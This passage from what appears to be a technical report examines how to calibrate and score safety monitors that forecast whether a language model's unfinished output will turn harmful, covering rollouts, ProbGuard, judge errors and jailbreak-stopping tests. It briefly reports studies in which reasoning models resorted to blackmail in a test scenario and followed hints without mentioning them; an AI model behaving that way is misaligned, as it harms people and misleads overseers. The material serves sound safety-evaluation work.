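where $\pi$ is the base rate. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* makes the separation explicit. It estimates how well each label explains the text, takes the difference of the two log-likelihoods as its score, and converts this into a probability on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. For any other base rate, one adds $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ to the score before converting it.

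For a monitor that gives only a probability, the odds correction used earlier for oversampling works for any change of base rate. If its scores are calibrated at base rate $\pi$ (after oversampling, the share of harm in the training mixture) and it will run at base rate $\pi'$, then

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. Where one output in 1,000 is harmful, the odds for the same score fall to $9\times0.001/0.999\approx0.009$, a risk of about 0.9%. At that base rate, a score has to reach 0.999 before the risk reaches 50%. In the running example, where 3.6% of outputs are harmful, a score of 0.9 would mean a risk of about 25%.

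*Class weighting* has the same effect as oversampling, but developers multiply the loss on harmful examples by a factor $w$ instead of changing the data. Minimizing $-wp\ln f-(1-p)\ln(1-f)$ gives odds of $w\,p/(1-p)$, so the trained monitor's odds are $w$ times too high, and dividing them by $w$ corrects them. A common choice is to make both classes count equally, which for 36 harmful outputs in 1,000 means a $w$ of about 27. With that weight, a monitor that separates outputs as B does would give 0.98 to the suspicious outputs and 0.15 to the rest, which makes it very similar to C.

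These corrections matter for reading published results because the same score stands for different risks at different base rates. An informative score that is calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark therefore can't also be calibrated on a mostly harmless one. The calibration averages in *Safety Reconstructed* include PHTest, where every prompt is harmless, so the correct risk is always zero. Precision, F1 and AUPRC also depend on the base rate. In Hu's balanced test, Qwen2.5-32B raised false alarms on 18.6% of benign items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, so 83% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and 3.6% harm, only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

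Hu finds that the best model changes with the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B does best when misses and false alarms weigh equally, but OLMo-2-7B, which has many misses and few false alarms, does best when at most 5% of content is harmful. Part of this difference arises because the comparison reuses the verdicts each model gave on balanced data. If an operator first corrected Qwen's scores for the lower base rate, Qwen would flag fewer items and raise fewer false alarms.

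The odds correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless outputs has changed, and that scores within each class are distributed as before. It therefore can't repair a monitor when new kinds of harm appear or a different model writes the outputs. It also requires the new base rate, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. If a judge labels 10,000 outputs and finds 10 harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice the observed rate of 1 in 1,000, and every small risk the operator computes from the observed rate will be off by the same factor.

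## How can the true risk of an unfinished output be estimated?

A language model can finish the same partial output many times, whereas a sports forecaster sees only one ending per game. For example, an operator can stop the model after 50 tokens, save the prefix and have the model finish it 100 times. Each of these completions is a *rollout*. If a judge marks 27 of the 100 rollouts harmful, the risk at that prefix is about 27%, and the operator can compare the monitor's forecast with that figure.

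Rollouts have to be sampled under the same conditions in which the model will run. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often three models answered individual questions correctly at different temperatures (the setting that controls sampling randomness). When gpt-oss-20b answered trivia questions at a temperature of 0.25 instead of 1.0, its overall success rate changed by less than one percentage point, but its success rates on individual questions typically changed by about 14 points. Rollouts made at one temperature can therefore give the wrong risk for a prefix at another, even when the base rate barely changes.

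### The error that no monitor can avoid

Let $f$ be the forecast at a prefix, $r$ the risk there and $Y$ the outcome label. The expected Brier penalty at that prefix is $(f-r)^2+r(1-r)$, as the proof that the score is proper showed. Averaging over all prefixes of the same length gives

$$\underbrace{E[(f-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{E[(f-r)^2]}_{\text{error against the true risk}}+\underbrace{E[r(1-r)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

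The irreducible term depends on the writing model and the prefix length, but not on the monitor. Yang and colleagues prove the same identity for forecasts that predict, before a model has written anything, whether it will answer a question correctly.

This identity limits how sharp a forecast can be. The average of $r$ is the base rate $\pi$, so the score of a constant forecast splits into

$$\pi(1-\pi)=\mathrm{Var}(r)+E[r(1-r)],$$

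and the highest possible skill is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(\pi(1-\pi))$. A calibrated monitor's forecasts can't vary more than the risks do, because each forecast equals the average risk of the prefixes that get it, and averaging never increases variance.

In the running example, the risk after 50 tokens is 60% for 50 outputs and 0.63% for the other 950, so the irreducible term is 0.0180 and the highest possible skill is 48%. Suppose that by 200 tokens, the risk has risen to 90% for 30 of the 50 and fallen to 15% for the other 20, while the remaining 950 haven't changed. The irreducible term is then 0.0112 and the highest possible skill is 68%. A monitor with a skill of 45% is therefore close to the best possible after 50 tokens but mediocre after 200.

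Two rollouts per prefix are enough to estimate this limit. The two rollouts disagree with probability $2r(1-r)$, so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the irreducible term. At the second position, about 22 of the 1,000 pairs would disagree.

### How much noise the rollouts leave

Let $\hat r$ be the share of $N$ rollouts that end in harm. It is right on average, with a variance of $r(1-r)/N$. The expected squared distance from a forecast to a target that averages $r$ is $(f-r)^2$ plus the target's variance, so using $\hat r$ as the target instead of a single outcome gives

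$$E[(f-\hat r)^2]=E[(f-r)^2]+\frac{E[r(1-r)]}{N}.$$

With $N=1$ this is the ordinary Brier score. The score falls with more rollouts, even though the monitor hasn't changed. In the example, a monitor that reported the exact risks after 50 tokens would score 0.0180 against single outcomes but 0.0011 against averages of 16 rollouts. Scores based on different numbers of rollouts aren't comparable until the noise is subtracted.

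Yang and colleagues derive the correction, which subtracts $\hat r(1-\hat r)/(N-1)$ from the squared error for each prefix. The average of $\hat r(1-\hat r)$ is $r(1-r)(N-1)/N$, so on average the correction removes exactly the noise term. All monitors tested on the same rollouts get the same deduction, so their ranking stays the same, but the ratios between their scores change.

One outcome per generation isn't enough to tell whether each of the 50 suspicious outputs had a 60% risk of harm, or whether 30 were certain to end in harm and 20 were certain not to. Multiple rollouts from each prefix can also distinguish these cases. With 16 rollouts per prefix, the share that end in harm would vary around 60% in the first case, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. In the second case, it would be either 0% or 100% for every prefix.

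Yang and colleagues use 100 samples per question. For a single question with a 50% success rate, the margin of error is then about plus or minus ten percentage points, and halving it would take about 385 samples. Scores averaged over a whole dataset need fewer samples per question, and in most of their tests 100 was enough for stable scores. For a reliability diagram, it is better to use a fixed number of rollouts to cover more prefixes. One rollout from each of 16,000 prefixes gives a more precise frequency than 16 from each of 1,000, because rollouts from the same prefix share its risk.

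### Restarting a chain of thought

Researchers have used rollouts mostly to study reasoning. Macar and colleagues put four reasoning models in a scenario where a model could resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 reasoning chains that had ended in blackmail, resampled the continuation 100 times from every sentence, and had a language model judge the endings. At that rate, a 40-sentence chain takes 4,000 completions.

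In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint at a wrong answer. They picked chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved the first few sentences to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 endings. As they moved more sentences, the share of endings with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so a good monitor of these chains would have had to raise its forecast gradually too.

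*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence by comparing 100 rollouts that keep it with 100 that start just before it. With 100 rollouts in each group, a change of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance when the risk is near 50%. Resampling reveals little when the ending hardly varies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any step of its reasoning. In such cases, $r(1-r)$ is close to zero throughout the chain.

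These methods need two changes before they can test calibration. Chains chosen because they ended in blackmail are riskier than other chains that look the same halfway through, so a test has to sample prefixes as they naturally occur. The model should also write the prefixes itself. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail changed the outcome less than inserting sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point.

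The closest precedent for calibrating a monitor is work on *process reward models*, which score partial solutions to math problems. Developers often interpret the score as the chance of reaching the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with the share of rollouts that succeeded and found that the scores were too high. On problems from AIME, a difficult school math competition, one leading reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51 when it scored the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model has no information about which model will continue the solution, so its score can't account for a weak one.

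Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and binning did poorly on AIME because they adjust all equal scores by the same amount. Park and colleagues instead retrained the last layer of the reward model on rollouts, which let the correction depend on the problem and the step. The ECE fell to 0.07. Part of the gain on the hardest problems may come from learning to predict failure. For the weakest model, which solves 0.4% of AIME problems, the Brier score against rollouts fell from 0.19 to 0.003, but a forecast of zero for every prefix would also score about 0.004 or less.

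Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, predict a distribution for the success probability. This distinguishes a prefix known to have a 50% chance of success from one that may have a 10% or a 90% chance. Their method improved calibration further for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. The same approach could give an operator a cautious upper estimate of the risk of harm.

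### ProbGuard

Kavumba and colleagues applied rollouts to safety monitoring in April 2026. They sampled 16 continuations of each prefix, four from each of four models, and trained their monitor on the average score that a guard model gave them. Training on the highest score instead reduced the share of harmful responses the monitor missed from 4.9% to 3.8%, but increased false alarms on harmless ones from 4.5% to 6.8%. The highest score also doesn't estimate risk. With a yes-or-no judge, a prefix with a 5% risk would get an average target of 56%, the chance that at least one of 16 rollouts is harmful. Kavumba and colleagues tested the monitor's classification and timing, but not the accuracy of its probabilities.

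Huang and colleagues tested the probabilities when they presented ProbGuard in August 2026. They trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts from three datasets, PKU, WildGuard and SEval, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts from each. Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B wrote the answers. From each prefix, the researchers sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, and CalibEval, a judge they had trained, labelled each one. The target $\hat r$ is the share labelled harmful, so it excludes harm that would begin after the 512-token limit.

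ProbGuard's input is the prompt and the writing model's 50 most likely tokens at each step. Huang and colleagues rescale the probabilities $p_{ij}$ of these tokens to sum to one and translate each token into the vocabulary of ProbGuard, which is itself a language model. They then average the tokens' embeddings $e_{ij}$ (the vectors that represent them), weighted by probability:

$$z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}p_{ij}\,e_{ij}.$$

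The vector $z_i$ summarizes the options at step $i$ but not which one the model drew. Earlier draws can be inferred indirectly from later steps, but the input contains no information about the last draw.

The training loss is the logarithmic score with the rollout average $\hat r$ in place of a yes-or-no outcome, $-\hat r\ln f-(1-\hat r)\ln(1-f)$, where $f$ is the forecast. The loss is linear in $\hat r$, so noise in the targets averages out, and the expected loss is lowest when $f$ equals the risk as measured by the judge.

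#### Results after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues trained on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and tested on prefixes of 5 to 20. Their main comparison uses ten-token prefixes and 13 baselines. This table gives ProbGuard's scores beside the best baseline score in each setting. Lower scores are better.

| Writing model | Dataset | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best baseline | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best baseline |
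|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 0.0249 | 0.0979 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.1172 | 0.0259 | 0.0999 |
| Qwen3-8B | SEval | 0.0563 | 0.2112 | 0.0539 | 0.1187 |
| Llama3-8B | PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0881 | 0.0275 | 0.1075 |
| Llama3-8B | WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0838 | 0.0466 | 0.1238 |
| Llama3-8B | SEval | 0.0690 | 0.1338 | 0.0989 | 0.0942 |
| Gemma2-9B | PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0088 |
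| Gemma2-9B | WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0391 | 0.0130 | 0.0290 |
| Gemma2-9B | SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0697 | 0.0347 | 0.0600 |

The abstract's claim that ProbGuard has the best calibration in all nine settings holds for the Brier score but not for ECE, which is slightly lower for another monitor on Llama3-8B and SEval. Huang and colleagues also report that ProbGuard cuts the average Brier score by 79.6% and the average ECE by 71.9% relative to Qwen3Guard-Stream, the baseline with the best averages. Compared with the best baseline in each setting, it cuts the Brier score by about 70%.

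Most of this advantage seems to come from the training target rather than from using probabilities as input. A version that read ordinary tokens but trained on the same targets had a Brier score of 0.0159 for Qwen3-8B on PKU, close to ProbGuard's 0.0141, and a better ECE (0.0179 against 0.0249). The probabilities helped more on Llama3-8B, where the token version scored 0.0286 and ProbGuard 0.0227.

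#### How much of the score is noise

ProbGuard's "Brier score" is the squared difference from the rollout average, so it contains the noise term $E[r(1-r)]/16$. Huang and colleagues didn't subtract it, but their test of the number of rollouts, again for Qwen3-8B on PKU after ten tokens, makes it possible to estimate it. They compared smaller samples with 128 rollouts per prefix:

| Rollouts | Typical difference (RMSE) | Rank correlation | Safe/unsafe verdicts changed | Implied $E[r(1-r)]$ |
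|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.856 | 5.6% | 0.088 |
| 16 | 0.071 | 0.920 | 3.6% | 0.092 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 0.960 | 2.8% | 0.090 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.8% | 0.083 |

The last column is calculated from their figures. If the smaller samples are subsets of the 128, the squared difference should equal $E[r(1-r)]\,(1/N-1/128)$, and dividing it by the term in parentheses gives nearly the same value in every row. With $E[r(1-r)]$ at about 0.09, the noise from 16 rollouts is about 0.0056, or 40% of ProbGuard's score of 0.0141. If the samples were independent of the 128, the noise would be about a third of the score.

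Subtracting the noise leaves a squared error of about 0.0085 against the true risk (as CalibEval measures it), which corresponds to a typical error of nine percentage points. The correction makes ProbGuard look better, because the best baseline's score in this setting was eight times ProbGuard's before it and is about 13 times afterwards. Against single outcomes, however, ProbGuard would have an ordinary Brier score of about 0.10 and the baseline about 0.20, because both include the irreducible 0.09. The published 0.0141 is therefore not comparable with Brier scores from studies that use one outcome per generation.

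Noise also complicates the claim that ProbGuard improves as it reads more. Between 5 and 20 tokens, the largest version's Brier score fell from 0.0174 to 0.0157 and its ECE from 0.0227 to 0.0140. The Brier score fell from 0.0195 to 0.0167 for the version with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.0241 to 0.0232 for the one with 0.6 billion. As text accumulates, the ending becomes less uncertain, so the rollout averages become less noisy. If $E[r(1-r)]$ fell by 0.027 over those 15 tokens, that alone would account for the largest version's improvement in Brier score.

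#### Weak baselines

A constant forecast of 0.5 can't have a squared error above 0.25, whatever the targets are. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, eight of the 13 baselines have errors above 0.25, and three have errors above 0.5. Huang and colleagues don't report recalibrating any baseline. They also don't report the error of a constant forecast at the average risk, which is needed to calculate skill. Many of the baselines were built to detect harm in the text they are given, and few answers contain any harm in their first ten tokens.

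Recalibration can reverse such a comparison. One of the baselines, P(True), asks a model a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes" as the forecast. Yang and colleagues tested a version in which Qwen3-8B predicted whether it would answer difficult factual questions correctly. Its Brier score was 0.601, about 20 times that of a trained probe (0.031). Isotonic regression on training data lowered it to 0.028, slightly better than the probe's score. ProbGuard may well beat recalibrated baselines too, since it trained on the right target, but the published comparison can't show by how much.

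#### Stopping jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard as an alarm against six kinds of *jailbreak*, attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They took 100 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and let each monitor stop Qwen3-8B after ten tokens. Without a monitor, 54% of the attacks succeeded on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The largest ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.83% and 0.67%, and no kind of attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. In total, 9 of 1,200 attempts succeeded against it, compared with 29 against the best baseline, Llama Guard 3.

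All the requests in this test are harmful, so a monitor that stopped every answer would score a perfect 0%. The results include no false-alarm rate on benign prompts. Huang and colleagues set each monitor's threshold for the best F1 on held-out PKU data, which discourages indiscriminate stopping on that data but doesn't show how often the monitors would stop answers to ordinary requests. The test is also weak evidence of calibration. Llama Guard 3 came second even though its Brier score for Qwen3-8B on PKU was 0.40, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best-calibrated baseline on average, let through 9.4% of the attacks.

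### What judge errors do to the risk

More rollouts reduce sampling noise but not the judge's errors. Suppose the judge marks a share $t$ of harmful outputs as harmful (its true-positive rate) and a share $u$ of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A prefix with risk $r$ then has an apparent risk of

$$q=t\,r+u\,(1-r).$$

Huang and colleagues measured $t=0.944$ and $u=0.058$ for CalibEval on PKU, taking the dataset's annotations as the truth. If 3.6% of outputs are harmful, CalibEval labels about 9.0% as harmful, and more than 60% of those labels are wrong. A monitor calibrated to CalibEval would overstate the base rate by a factor of 2.5 and forecast 5.8% for a prefix with no risk. ProbGuard's published scores can't show this problem, because CalibEval supplied both the training and test targets.

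If the error rates are known and the same for all prefixes, solving for $r$ gives the correction:

$$r=\frac{q-u}{t-u}=\frac{q-0.058}{0.886}.$$

The correction turns an apparent risk of 9.0% back into 3.6% and leaves one of 50% at about 50%. It therefore matters most for small risks, where it is also least reliable. The reported accuracy implies that about half of the PKU test set was harmless. If the set had 1,000 responses, CalibEval's false-positive rate was estimated from about 500 of them and could plausibly be between 4% and 8%. Each percentage point of error in that rate shifts the corrected risk by about 1.1 points. If the true false-positive rate were 4%, the formula would estimate a real risk of 3.6% as 1.6%.

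Error rates measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the harmful-label counts and agreement rates imply that the judge's false-positive rate was 2.8% if the first human auditor was right and 7.3% if the second was. But the judge marked only 3.66% of the whole corpus as harmful, so the 7.3% rate can't apply there, and using it in the formula would give a negative risk. The share of harmful labels was about four times as high in the audited sample as in the corpus, so the sample probably had more borderline cases as well.

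General-purpose models had much higher false-positive rates on PKU. GPT-5 marked 41% of the responses annotated as harmless as harmful, and Gemini 3 Pro marked 39%. Some of the difference is probably disagreement about what counts as harm, since CalibEval has an advantage if it learned the dataset's conventions in training. Either way, a monitor's forecasts can match only one definition of harm.

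When harm is rare, checking the judge's labels by hand is safer than relying on the formula. People review all the outputs the judge marked harmful, or a random sample of them, and a random sample of the rest. Averaging the share of truly harmful outputs in each group, weighted by group size, gives the corrected rate without assuming a false-positive rate. Doing this separately for low, middle and high forecasts also shows whether the judge's errors depend on the kind of text.

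### Risks of one in a thousand

Sixteen rollouts say almost nothing about small risks. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, all 16 will be harmless 98.4% of the time, and 16 harmless rollouts are compatible with any risk up to about 17%. It takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing one harmful ending. To estimate the risk with a standard error of 10% of its value, one needs

$$N=\frac{1-r}{0.1^2\,r}\approx100{,}000.$$

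These numbers are for a perfect judge. With CalibEval's error rates, a true risk of 0.1% would be measured as 5.89%, and a true risk of zero as 5.80%. Reaching the same precision would then take about seven million rollouts, and the operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

Even ranking small risks is difficult. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which simulates patients' futures from health records, considers an outcome with an average risk of 1 in 10,000. With 100 rollouts each, a patient at ten times that risk scores higher than an average patient only 9.43% of the time, because both usually score zero.

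One remedy is *importance sampling*, which draws outputs from a model that produces harm more often and then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the target model less safe by shifting its internal activations. They sample $k$ outputs $x_i$ from this altered model $q$ and compute

$$\hat r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

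where $p$ is the original model's probability for the output and $h$ is 1 if the judge finds it harmful. If the altered model is 50 times as likely to write some harmful answer, that answer counts for a fiftieth. The estimate is right on average, provided that the altered model can write everything the original can, but a few outputs with very large weights can make it erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models or return to the original one after the first tokens. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500. They started from complete prompts, but the formula works equally well from a prefix.

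They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but across the 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. These counts are very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions that the model always answered harmlessly.

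*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calculates the risk instead of estimating it by sampling. It builds a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed depth and has a judge label the end of each branch. Working backwards from these labels, it sets the value of each node to the average value of its children, weighted by their probabilities, so the value at the root is the exact probability of harm within the tree. But the tree omits the less likely tokens and everything beyond its depth. It also grows quickly, reaching almost ten million endings after ten steps with five options each.

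*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explores only the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When the text on a branch is already harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total cannot exceed the true risk, as defined by the harm classifier, so it can prove that a monitor's forecast is too low but not too high.

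## How should calibration and skill be tracked as the text grows?

An operator who has checked a monitor's forecasts after 50 tokens still doesn't know how good they are after 10 or 500. A straightforward remedy is to repeat the check at many positions, and statisticians who study live sports forecasts have worked out how to do this. Yeh and colleagues examined the home-win probabilities that ESPN, an American sports network, publishes for National Basketball Association (NBA) games and updates a few hundred times per game.

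### A reliability diagram at every moment

Yeh and colleagues fitted rival models to the 2017–18 season and tested all the forecasts on 1,213 games from 2018–19. Each game has one forecast and one outcome at any moment of regular playing time, which is enough to draw a reliability diagram for that moment. They group the forecasts into ten bins by rank and put a confidence interval around the share of home wins in each bin. They then line up the diagrams for all moments to form a *calibration surface*, in which the upper ends of the intervals make one sheet and the lower ends make another. If the forecasts are calibrated, the plane where the frequency of home wins equals the forecast should lie between the two sheets.

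The intervals need care when a bin contains few events. The textbook interval for a share has zero width if no event occurred, so any forecast above zero would fall outside it. An operator monitoring rare harm will have many bins with no events. Yeh and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead. For a bin with $n$ cases and no events, its upper end is $\kappa^2/(n+\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is 2.81 for ten bins at 95% confidence. This gives 7.3% for 100 outputs and 44% for 10. Yeh and colleagues also set aside forecasts below 0.5% or above 99.5% and check them separately. A safety monitor may give most outputs a risk below 0.5%, so its low forecasts need their own bins.

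ESPN's forecasts were broadly calibrated throughout the game, but the test could miss sizable errors. Each bin holds about 121 games, so for shares near 50% the interval extends about 12 percentage points either way, and forecasts ten points off could pass. Using 8,265 NBA games, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner did find calibration gaps, mostly late in games and at forecasts near 0 or 1.

A constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' win rate over the previous decade, was also calibrated at every moment. A regression on the score difference that omitted home advantage was badly calibrated early in the game but improved later. A single diagram that pooled all moments could have hidden the early miscalibration.

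### A rival based on the prompt alone

To measure skill, Yeh and colleagues compared ESPN's Brier score with those of several simple regressions, fitted separately at each moment. Over the whole game, ESPN did significantly better than regressions on team strength alone, on the score difference alone, or on team strength and which team was leading. It did not do significantly better than a regression on team strength and the score difference. That regression scored better for most of the game, though never significantly, and ESPN was ahead only in the final moments.

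The regression result suggests that ESPN's updates during the game added little information beyond its pre-game forecast and the current score. It doesn't show that a simple formula can replace ESPN's whole system, because the regression took its measure of team strength from that pre-game forecast.

A monitor's counterpart to the pre-game forecast is a risk estimated from the prompt alone. Recalibrating this risk at each position by Platt scaling, on separate data, makes it a fair baseline. A stronger baseline would add a crude feature of the text, such as whether the answer opened with a stock refusal, which is about as close as text comes to a score difference. If a monitor can't beat these baselines, its reading of the answer adds little to the forecast.

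Prompts alone can be very informative about whether an answer will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on prompts alone. On a test set in which 3.6% of examples were harmful, four of them reached an AUPRC of 0.38 to 0.51, which is 55% to 72% of their full-answer AUPRC. The classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer AUPRC after 30% of the answer, but these four reached most of that from the prompt alone. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 after 30% of the answer, so nearly all of its signal came from the answer. None of the five had been trained on prompts alone, and one trained that way might do better.

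A monitor that relies on the prompt can also appear to foresee harm. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their streaming guard on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer stayed harmless and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard's first alarm on the harmful answers came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. But in about three quarters of the pairs where it stopped the harmful answer, it also stopped the harmless one. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was mostly classifying the prompt. In ordinary traffic a forecast should use the prompt, since some prompts are riskier than others. Testing on pairs isolates what a monitor learns from the answer, and comparing it with a prompt-only monitor does the same on natural data.

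### Text has no game clock

An evaluator has to choose how to measure progress through an answer that a model is still writing. The remaining length of the answer, unlike the time left in a basketball game, is unknown.

Token count is the simplest measure of text length. *ForeSight*, for example, forecasts after just the first token. The count also shows how much text a user could already have seen. But models divide text into tokens differently, so 50 tokens from one model may contain more text than 50 from another. Chan and colleagues counted sentences in chains of thought, which avoids forecasts in the middle of a phrase. However, sentences vary greatly in length, and code and tables don't contain sentences.

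Mishra and colleagues measured progress as the fraction of the output completed, in steps of 10%. Every output then appears at every step, which keeps the base rate constant and makes the curve easy to read. But an operator can't act on the 10% mark, because it depends on the output's final length, which nobody knows until the model stops.

The unknown length also distorts tests of calibration. Suppose 100 outputs have the same first 20 tokens. Fifty are harmless refusals that end at 40 tokens, and the other 50 run to 200 tokens, 20 of them harmful. The correct risk after the first 20 tokens is 20%. But this prefix occurs at the 10% mark only in the long outputs, 40% of which are harmful, and at the 50% mark only in the short ones, none of which are harmful. A monitor that correctly forecasts 20% would therefore seem to understate the risk by half at the 10% mark and overstate it at the 50%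 mark.

*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) describes a condition from the statistician Philip Dawid that rules out this mistake. Whether a forecast enters the test may depend only on information available before the outcome. Selecting forecasts at the 50-token mark meets the condition, since we know by then that the model has written 50 tokens and hasn't stopped. Selecting them at the start of the final answer, after a chain of thought, also meets it. Selecting them by the fraction completed doesn't, though that fraction is still useful for describing where in an answer the evidence lies.

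Even for that purpose, the share of the response read can mislead about timing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that this share, measured when the monitor stops the model, doesn't show whether the harm had already begun. Showing that requires marking where the harm starts and counting from there. An annotator can mark that point only afterwards, so counting from it suits measurements of warning time but not tests of calibration.

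### Only the unfinished outputs remain

When progress is measured in tokens, only outputs longer than 200 tokens remain to be forecast after that point, and they aren't a random sample because refusals are often short. This invented table covers 1,000 outputs, 36 of them harmful. The last two columns give the Brier score of a monitor that forecasts using only that row's base rate.

| Tokens written | Unfinished outputs | Harmful in the end | Base rate | Brier score, unfinished outputs | Brier score, all 1,000 |
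|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 600 | 34 | 5.7% | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 300 | 28 | 9.3% | 0.085 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 0.106 | 0.011 |

The base rate more than triples because harmless outputs drop out of the test. A constant forecast of 3.6% would be calibrated at the start but far too low by token 500. To stay calibrated, even a monitor that used only the output's length would have to raise its forecast as the output grew.

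Among the unfinished outputs, the Brier score gets three times worse, even though the forecast is always the correct base rate. The last column also includes finished outputs, each with a score of zero, assuming that a judge labels each one as soon as it ends. With those included, the score for the same forecasts gets three times better. Both scores are legitimate, because the score for unfinished outputs describes the forecasts the monitor still has to make, while the score for all outputs describes how much uncertainty remains about the original 1,000. A report that plots the score over time has to state which one it uses.

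Skill scores should compare the monitor with the base rate at each position, because using 3.6% throughout would reward a monitor for detecting that the output is long. AUPRC also depends on the base rate, so a random monitor's AUPRC would rise from about 0.036 to 0.12 over the table.

### One score for a whole generation

Two monitors can be compared on a single number by averaging each one's Brier score over all tokens. This average is proper, but it gives an 800-token answer twenty times the weight of a 40-token refusal. Averaging within each output first weights all outputs equally, but it makes the score improper.

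Take the 100 outputs with the same first 20 tokens again. Under equal weighting by output, a forecast counts for 1/40 if the output ends at 40 tokens and for 1/200 if it ends at 200. The forecast after 20 tokens with the lowest expected penalty is therefore

$$\frac{20/200}{50/40+50/200}\approx 7\%,$$

although the true risk is 20%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives the general result that a proper score becomes improper when one multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome. Length isn't the outcome, but here it is related to it, and that is enough.

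The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the evaluator stops counting a harmful output at its first harmful passage, at token 40, while harmless outputs run to 200 tokens. If each output has equal weight and the true risk is 20%, the early forecast with the best expected score is 56%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a similar fault in a platform that multiplied Brier scores by forecasters' participation rates. This encouraged high early forecasts on questions that can resolve early only if the event happens, such as whether a prominent figure would leave office. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that discounting scores over time can have the same effect. If an event can both happen early and be ruled out early, forecasters still have an incentive to misreport, but it is no longer obvious in which direction. This applies to harmful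 text, since a short refusal rules out harm early.

A fixed grid of positions avoids the problem. The evaluator chooses the positions in advance, for example 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, gives each a weight $w_k$, and computes

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k w_k\,u_{ik}\,(f_{ik}-y_i)^2,$$

where $u_{ik}$ is 1 if output $i$ is unfinished at position $k$ and 0 otherwise. When the monitor makes its forecast, both $w_k$ and $u_{ik}$ are already settled, so the expected penalty is lowest at the true risk. Long outputs still count more often than short ones, but at most seven times with this grid. The weights can also reflect how much an early forecast is worth to the operator.

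In a test, the evaluator should let the model finish after an alarm and score the remaining positions too. If scoring stops at the alarm, the monitor's forecasts determine which penalties count. Suppose a forecast of 50% triggers the alarm, six positions remain to be scored, and the true risk stays at 30%. With equal weights, correct forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.21 at each position, or 1.26 in total. A forecast of 50% at the first position has an expected penalty of 0.25 and ends the scoring, so exaggerating the risk cuts the total by about four fifths. Averaging the penalties over the scored positions doesn't fix this, because an early alarm can preserve a good average from before the risk rose.

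### Is the difference larger than chance?

Lai and colleagues compared rain forecasts for Queens, New York, made one to seven days ahead. The one-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125. The two-day forecasts were worse by 0.021, with a margin of error of 0.010, and each further day added between 0.007 and 0.020. The increases were all significant except from four days to five and from six to seven. An operator can compare a monitor's forecasts after 50 and 200 tokens in the same way, as long as outputs that finish in between stay in the comparison with a score of zero.

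Their method also works for two monitors at one position. If these give output $i$ the forecasts $a_i$ and $b_i$, and its true risk is $r_i$, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}4\,(a_i-b_i)^2\,r_i(1-r_i)}.$$

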